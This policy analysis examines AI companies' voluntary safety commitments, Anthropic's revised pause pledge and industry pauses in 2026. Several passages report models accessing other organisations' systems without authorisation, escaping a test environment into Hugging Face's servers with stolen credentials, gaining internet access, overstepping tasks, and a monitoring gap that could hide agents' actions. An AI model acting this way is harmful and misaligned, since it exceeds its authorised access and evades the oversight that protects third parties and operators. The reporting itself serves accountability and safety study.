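In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). That November, at the international AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park, he welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He said Britain's new AI Safety Institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models before companies deployed them in 2024.

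The public knows this promise mainly from the government's description, and no company appears to have published its own version. Accounts also differ on which companies made it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* refers to four major developers that agreed to testing before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, while accounts of later reporting by Politico list Meta instead of Microsoft.

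Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four, all but Google DeepMind, had not yet given the institute access before release, according to Computer Weekly. Sunak had been talking about models due in 2024, so April was early to judge most of them. But Anthropic had already released a major model, Claude 3, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. This is a fair point, because a nearly finished version of a model may exist only shortly before its release, though it would have been more persuasive if made before the summit.

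The British government did not respond by making access compulsory. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough given the problems with access, a government spokesperson said that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

OpenAI and Anthropic became more open to government testing. By the end of 2024, both had signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes both companies as building closer relationships with testing bodies.

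In 2024, Google DeepMind was the one company that Politico found keeping the promise to give the British institute access to models before release, but it failed to keep that promise a year later. Time magazine reported in August 2025 that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without first giving the institute access. A spokesperson said that Google DeepMind had shared the model with the institute, but this was not before its release. Keeping a voluntary promise for one model is weak evidence that a company will keep it for the next, especially when nobody has written down which models the promise covers.

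### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates made a more demanding promise. Each would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies' promised safety frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

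The six signatories missing from METR's list of companies with published frameworks in December 2025 were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Unless they had published something that METR did not count, they were already ten months late. METR's list does not show which of the other ten met the deadline, but it suggests that the promise had some effect, since METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies.

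A company can publish a framework without putting the central promise in it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the ten frameworks that signatories had published, all except Cohere's, but found conditions for halting development in only six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other four companies, Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere, had also agreed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. So six of the sixteen companies had written both conditions into a framework, and one of the six, Anthropic, dropped its pledge to pause two months later.

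Outsiders can't tell whether any company has broken the central promise, which requires a company to stop only if it concludes that it can't bring a model's risk below a limit that it chose. A company may never reach that conclusion, either because its safeguards are good or because its assessments are careless.

The best-documented allegation of a breach concerns a lesser promise, to "publicly report" on models' capabilities and risks. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). They objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, which it published only later. Hersey reports a related worry among civil-society groups, that Google was failing to meet its commitments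 by releasing models in a new way.

Google can argue that it broke no rule. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on a new model. They also let a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, although the company should then share more with governments or other trusted bodies. But the lawmakers had the better argument about the promise's purpose, because a safety report published after a release can't help outsiders judge beforehand whether the release is safe.

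### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring, an internal team to check it, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The monitoring covers training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The committee receives reports from everyone involved and must make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

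The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. The Western Journal quotes its text as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats the accord as a turn towards lighter oversight. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, whereas the accord relies on companies to police themselves.

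None of the four controls requires a company to delay or withhold a model. The company has promised to fix the monitoring if an auditor finds that it doesn't work, but it may keep training in the meantime. The auditor's findings go to the board committee and need not be published.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard from political theory that helps in judging this arrangement. A party is accountable if others can observe its conduct, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. A determined board committee might meet all three conditions inside a company, but the accord gives the public none of them. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates AI companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design, but notes that the ratings are one analyst's judgments.

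The deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December 2026 cover five steps, according to CNA.

| Step | Due | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company has made an announcement |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Whether there is an auditor, if the company or the auditor confirms it |
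| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Very little, since a company could rename an existing team |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| Board committee meets to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Nothing, unless the company discloses the meeting |

Outsiders can learn only a little even from the steps they can check. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor for a narrow job with limited access, and its announcement would look much the same as one for a thorough audit.

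The accord is still better designed than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it provides for an outside auditor, while the earlier commitments included no way to monitor what companies did. The researchers who scored the 2023 commitments recommended going further, for example by having companies publish a report six months after signing on how they had met each promise. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but the companies have not agreed to write one.

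### Which promises did companies keep most often?

Companies have most often kept promises to publish or join something. All sixteen companies in the disclosure study had reported what their models can do and had joined a body for sharing information, and ten of the sixteen Seoul signatories had published a framework. Companies did much worse on promises to give outsiders access or to give up something valuable. Only two companies could show that they shared information with the government. By April 2024, only one of four had given Britain access to its models before release. OpenAI's safety team seems to have received a small fraction of the chips it was promised.

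This pattern partly reflects what outsiders can see. They can see a published document but not a security programme, so promises to publish will look better kept even if companies treat every promise alike. But visibility can't explain the whole pattern, since the findings on access and chips came from reporters and their sources rather than from a count of published documents. Cost doesn't fully explain it either, because no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would be among the cheapest promises to keep.

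Many of the promises that companies kept required little that they wouldn't have done anyway. According to the disclosure study, the market already rewards a company for reporting what its models can do, so a perfect score on that question is weak evidence that promises change what companies do. The Seoul frameworks are better evidence, because most of the companies that published one seem to have done so after promising to. That promise was easy to keep and had a fixed date, and anyone could check it, yet six of the sixteen companies still had no framework on METR's list ten months after the deadline. The promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is similar, so most of the accord's signatories will probably keep it. The record gives much less reason to expect that they will let the auditor see enough to find a serious problem.

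## How does a pause clause work, and why did Anthropic drop its pledge?

Most pause clauses are part of an if-then commitment, a promise that takes effect only if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Readers commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, quoted the usual formula: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to install them. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can agree on such a promise, because it places no burden on the developer until one does.

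### The parts of a pause clause

A complete pause clause has a trigger, a test that detects it, someone who decides, a list of activities that stop, a condition for resuming, and a rule about who may change the text. The second major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had all six.

One of the pledge's triggers was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, which Anthropic defined as fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate into one. It measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better methods. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a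 year over that period (4.2 for more computing power, times 2.8 for better algorithms, times 3 for improvements after pretraining), so the threshold was growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

Anthropic had to run a full set of tests when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Its testers had to use versions without safety training, because a model's refusals may mask what it can do. Unless Anthropic could show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

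The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. If the required safeguards were not ready, the two could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were available, Anthropic would replace a released model with a weaker one, or delete the weights of a model it could not secure. It would also pause any training run whose model had become as capable as the one it could not secure. Training could resume once the company had met the required security standard and established that the standard was sufficient. The two could also propose changes to the policy, but the board had to approve them after consulting the trust.

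The same two people therefore decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, whether interim measures were good enough and whether training could resume. They also settled what ambiguous passages meant.

A hypothetical company has this clause: "If a model can break into a hospital's network unaided, we will stop training and using more capable models until outside auditors approve our safeguards." The board must approve any change to the clause six months in advance. Each row below weakens only one part, to show why that part matters.

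| Part | Weakened version | How the company could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model poses "a serious cyber risk" | It decides that the risk is not serious |
| Test | The model gets one attempt | The model fails, although it would succeed once in 20 attempts |
| Decision | The head of sales decides whether the model passed | He overrules the testers to protect a launch he has promised to customers |
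| Activities | Only public release stops | It uses the model internally to build a stronger one |
| Resumption | The pause ends after 30 days | It waits, then restarts with the same safeguards |
| Amendment | The chief executive can change the text at any time | She raises the trigger on the day the result arrives |

The test is the easiest part to weaken without anyone noticing. With a single attempt, a test would miss the ability of the model in the table 95% of the time, but with 60 attempts it would miss it only about 5% of the time. In a review of the policy's first year, which is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its own tests had similarly left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company had also finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed the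 tests to leave the safety margin the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of 2024. But it responded partly by relaxing the rules. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed margin, because Anthropic argued that rushed tests were worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. Those technical arguments are reasonable, but the change also shows how a company can end a breach by rewriting the rule.

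### From the 2023 pledge to the last version that kept it

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. "Scaling" meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic grouped the procedures into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its models at the time at level 2, set out requirements for level 3, and promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. It expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might apply within a year or two.

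Anthropic drew attention to the pledge. It announced that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

In the 2023 text, Anthropic wrote in a footnote on how to measure danger that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Its stated reason was to avoid a race to the bottom. But the pledge was never quite unconditional. According to Karnofsky, the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers were not following similar ones.

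The 2024 version made this an explicit escape clause, also in a footnote. The clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic then "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the danger itself. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

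This reasoning departs from the 2023 footnote. Suppose a company's unguarded model would raise the chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 5% if no similar model existed. If a rival has already released one, the company's model might raise it only from 5% to 5.5%. The model is far too dangerous to release if judged by the first increase, but adds little risk if judged by the second. A more reckless rival therefore makes it easier for every other company to justify matching it.

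The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) shows that the company narrowed other promises in 2025. In March it dropped its promise to define each level's tests before developing models at the level below, because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. In May, the month it first put level 3 safeguards into operation, it stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that criminals were more likely to get unrestricted use of a model by tricking its safeguards than by stealing its weights. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether Anthropic had analyzed the threat better or had lowered the standard to what it could achieve in time.

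These changes left the main pledge in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

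The difference is largest for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use it, or a stolen copy, to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for these models includes ambitious security research, central records of its AI development and tougher tests of its safeguards, but it does not promise to reach the recommended level of protection.

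Two kinds of document took over much of the old policy's role. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for safety work, which Anthropic describes as public but "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

The only remaining duty to delay is in an appendix on competitors. It applies in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

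- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- **Every close competitor is careful.** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument themselves. It will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protection.

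If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither duty applies if even one close rival has weak safeguards, or if Anthropic cannot find out how good a close rival's safeguards are. This will probably be the usual case, because the leading companies are seldom far apart and Anthropic warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

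A pause also shrinks the lead that justifies it. Anthropic gives no figure for a significant lead, but suppose the company is five months ahead and counts anything above two months as significant. If it stops completely and its rivals continue at the same speed, its duty to delay ends after three months, even if it has made no progress on containing the danger.

The rewrite strengthened one part of the decision process. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must now both approve the report that makes this case. But the rewrite weakened the rule on notice, because in 2024 the company promised to publish changes before they took effect, and version 3.0 lets it publish them on the same day.

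Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the policy now reads that it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic could keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it. Later that month, Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

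Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated AI research twice. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has proved hard to define. Because "highly capable" now means past this threshold, each change to the definition also changes when Anthropic could have a duty to delay.

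### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says no company has yet faced this situation, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

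Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 gives three further reasons. First, test results have not been clear enough to persuade others to act. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments have done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, a company may be unable to meet the highest security standard alone. The research organisation RAND describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

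The old policy may also have discouraged honest assessments. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so nothing suggests that it was hiding a danger. Still, a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to decide such a close question in its own favour.

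The argument about rivals is weaker than it looks, because every developer that thinks itself more careful than the others can make it. If they all do, none of them pauses, even if each would have paused had the others done so. The argument also assumes that a pause by one leading company would not persuade other companies or their governments to slow down, and that useful safety research requires being at the frontier. Both may be true, but Anthropic gives little evidence for them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the argument also fails once racing is dangerous enough, because a leader then does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

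### Was the pledge ever binding?

*The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter essay on the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic's argument is serious but concludes that a stop under a company's own control can become "negotiable precisely when it is most needed". The strongest form of this objection is that a pledge was never binding if the company revised it when it began to constrain them. A pledge to pause matters only when the company would rather continue, and fear of losing to a rival is the most obvious reason to continue. Anthropic can hardly say that competition surprised it, since in 2023 it had refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. By 2026 it had also received much of the pledge's benefit, including in recruitment.

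The pledge seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour while the burden of complying was moderate, so calling it "never binding" goes too far. Anthropic developed filters to block dangerous chemical and biological content because its level 3 rules required them, and it says it met level 3 "at reasonable costs". It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. None of this shows that Anthropic would have accepted a pause that lost it the lead, and the company now declines to promise that it would.

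Defenders reply that an honest revision is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. Karnofsky says that Anthropic was always able to revise the policy, and that the company is responsible for giving people the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic could have kept its pledge in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The company announced the change before it reached those levels, which gave legislators and rivals a chance to stop relying on a pause that might never have come.

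That reply is a good defence of the way Anthropic changed its policy, but anyone who makes it concedes much of the objection. People had relied on the pledge, and their reading of it was reasonable. One commenter on Karnofsky's post granted that the standard if-then formula does not explicitly mention pausing alone, but thought it would be strange to read into it the words "unless other groups are not also delaying". The defence also covers only two options, revising the pledge honestly or keeping a hollow promise. Anthropic could instead have tried to make the pledge harder to abandon, for instance by asking legislators to enforce it. It favours something similar for the whole industry, writing in version 3.0 of its policy that outside bodies should probably judge all frontier developers' safety arguments. Until such bodies exist, the board that approved removing the old pledge can also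 remove the new duties to delay.

### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI kept a firmer rule with a narrower exception. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is lowering them and keep them stronger than the other developer's.

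Anthropic's 2024 clause was looser than OpenAI's in two respects. Anthropic could use it when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold, and the clause set no minimum for the safeguards that remained. OpenAI's clause does set a minimum, but it falls with the rival's standards. If the least careful developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could cut its own to slightly more than that, provided it still judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully grown.

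The wording in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is broader than either. The company warns that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It does not have to confirm that any particular event has occurred before relying on this warning, and the passage sets no minimum level of protection. A rival could not predict from the passage when Google DeepMind would stop following the framework.

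In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it. This pledge has the opposite kind of condition, because a rival's progress is supposed to make OpenAI race less. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would build human-level AI within two years. The idea has merit, since joining the leader would remove the pressure to cut safety that a close rival creates in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

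But the promise is badly incomplete as a clause. It has a rough trigger but no test for whether the trigger has been met. OpenAI also did not specify who at the company would decide or which activities count as competing. It left the details to be worked out case by case, so it would have to negotiate them with a rival when both companies have the most at stake.

### Does an escape clause weaken a promise?

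An escape clause weakens a promise only in situations where the company would otherwise have kept it. Suppose a company's models will fail ten safety tests, and in four of those cases a careless rival will be close behind and the company won't pause, whatever it has promised. Under a rigid pledge, it pauses at most six times, and it may pause far fewer times if it abandons the whole policy when the first careless rival appears. With an escape clause that it uses honestly, it suspends the promise in those four cases and still pauses in the other six. But if it can also falsely claim that its rival is careless in three of those six, it pauses only three times.

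The clause is therefore more likely to help if outsiders can check the event that triggers it, if the company loses something by using it, and if the suspension ends when the rival improves. OpenAI's version comes closest because it requires a public admission and sets a minimum, but OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold. None of the company clauses requires advance notice, which arms-control treaties commonly require before a state withdraws.

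It matters even more what a company must do when it does not know how careful its rivals are. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the duty to pause applied unless the company concluded that a rival was creating a serious risk without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, no duty to delay applies unless Anthropic has strong evidence that all its close rivals are careful, or clear evidence that it has no close rivals. Companies usually know little about one another's safeguards, so the new policy changed the default from pausing to continuing. Rivals could change this by showing Anthropic convincing evidence of their safety, but the condition covers all close rivals, so a single secretive one would free Anthropic from the duty.

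## What did the pauses of 2026 show rivals?

Anthropic's remaining duty to delay depends partly on evidence that its close rivals are careful. A company can supply some of that evidence by slowing down when this requires a sacrifice, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did several times in the second half of 2026. What rivals could learn from each pause depends on what the company gave up and whether a careless company would have done the same.

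### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because a party without that intent would not find it worth the price. Suppose a company gains V if others believe that it is careful. A pause separates careful companies from careless ones if

cost to a careful company ≤ V < cost to a careless company.

A pause might hurt a careless company more than a careful one, because the careless company has no use for the extra time and the careful one can use it for safeguards it wanted anyway. But if both would find the pause worthwhile, observers can't tell from it which kind of company they are dealing with.

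The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs by spending something it cannot recover whatever happens next, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands by committing itself publicly, so that it is penalised, for instance by voters, only if it backs down. Sunk costs can reveal what a party is like, but they don't change its later incentives. A company that gave up two weeks in August has no more reason to do so again in December. Tying hands does change the later decision, as a promise must to overcome time inconsistency.

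*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this idea to AI and adds two more types. Installment costs, such as the computing power for permanent monitoring, continue into the future. Reducible costs come at the start, but a party can recover some of them later. For example, a company that moves engineers from products to security loses their product work now, and recovers some of that loss if better security prevents a theft.

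### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed that in one case a model combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to find a way to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity. In its research clusters, OpenAI immediately halted work that let its frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access.

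A second worry followed on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was also slowing its testing while it improved security. The main pauses and delays of the following months were these:

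| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained internet access |
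| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, as the press reported on 28 September | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Its models accessed other organisations' systems |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic |
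| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Disclosed 30 November, with no end date | No specific incident |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | No incident |

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI announced the first two halts together, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It described the two-week pause in the past tense, so rivals probably learned of it only after it ended, too late to match it.

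OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the pause, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued too. OpenAI later wrote that by mid-August its median researcher was using AI agents daily, and that this usage would have cost a customer more than $600 a day. AI systems were therefore still helping OpenAI's researchers around the time of the pause, even though this is the activity that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

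OpenAI said its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that amount would rent 100,000 chips for about one to three days. Leaving that many chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million, but a company that pauses one kind of training can use the chips for other work.

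The new monitoring is a more lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, which is much less than 20% of the company's total. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff are therefore expected to stop when they are unsure, whereas the default in Anthropic's current policy is to continue. Outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI's staff follow the rule.

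The August pause is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions because the attack had left the company little choice. Suppose a rival initially thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be careful or careless. After such an attack, a careful company might pause 95% of the time and a careless one 80%, since even a careless company fears lawsuits and another break-in. The pause should therefore raise the rival's estimate that OpenAI is careful from 50% to only 54%. Without an attack, the chances of a pause might be 40% and 5%, and a pause would raise the estimate to 89%. These figures are invented, but with any plausible figures, a forced pause would be much weaker evidence than an unforced one.

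OpenAI may have had another selfish reason to pause, which was to keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort but argued that more researchers would have left without it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior safety staff had already left. If Freedman is right, rivals learned more about the values of OpenAI's staff than about those of the company. That might still reassure them, because staff who threaten to leave can make a company pause again.

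The holds on Astra are better evidence that OpenAI keeps its promises. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and the company tightened its controls on 7 August, when it only suspected that Astra had reached that level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A company looking for a loophole could have waited for that confirmation. But OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough, and it was already planning to revise the framework.

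The delay was also short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. It had intended the run for later versions of Astra, so pausing it did not directly delay this release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company built Astra on its largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 chips. Rivals had seen OpenAI give up some weeks of research and still release a new flagship model.

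### The September halt

The September halt was shorter but covered more, including internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. One of the company's research models had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, the halt also came soon after news that OpenAI's agents had overstepped their tasks on US government websites and found developers' access keys on one of them. Public pressure was therefore high, and this pause was hardly more voluntary than the first.

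OpenAI ended the halt on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI still ran AI agents during the halt, assigning teams of them to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these before resuming training. This is good evidence that it used the time for safety work, since a company interested only in appearances would not have published such embarrassing results.

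The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have unknowingly stayed paused for those extra 22 days, twice the length of OpenAI's own pause. Outsiders also could not be sure that OpenAI's repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

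OpenAI later said the halt had a real competitive cost, again without giving a figure. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost it more, because a model that never reaches customers earns nothing. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope. Withholding its successor for failing to do so suggests that the tests influence the company's decisions. Outsiders can see whether a company releases a model, but they rely on the company or on leaks to learn why it held one back.

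### Anthropic's delays

Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The statements are compatible, since the second concerned particular activities rather than whole models. But some of those environments were probably already paused when Anthropic made the first statement, and outsiders had no way to know.

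These halts came after Anthropic's models had accessed other organisations' systems, so they too are weak evidence of what the company would do unprompted. Its transfer of staff is better evidence, because Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, according to Fortune (2026), months before the attack on Hugging Face. This is a reducible cost, because Anthropic also benefits from being harder to hack.

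The pretraining delay is the best candidate for an unforced signal. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security work falls short by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

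Anthropic also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests that it used the time well, but also that it had a selfish reason to pause. A company with that many security issues risks having its models stolen, so it might want six weeks to fix them even if it cared only about profit. Amodei says the number is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. If so, other developers have the same reason to delay.

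Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November should have made delays more expensive, since it now has public shareholders to satisfy. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays to internal and commercial launches costly. Yet the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day he published his essay. That suggests the announcement didn't hurt the share price, but it doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay and investors may have been reacting to something else.

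Anthropic kept updating its Mythos and Fable models during the delay, and research other than pretraining continued, so the estimate Lifland reported for the delay's effect was only a few days. A rival that cares about revenue might see the delay as a substantial sacrifice, while one that worries about recursive self-improvement would see almost no sacrifice.

### The 14-day wait

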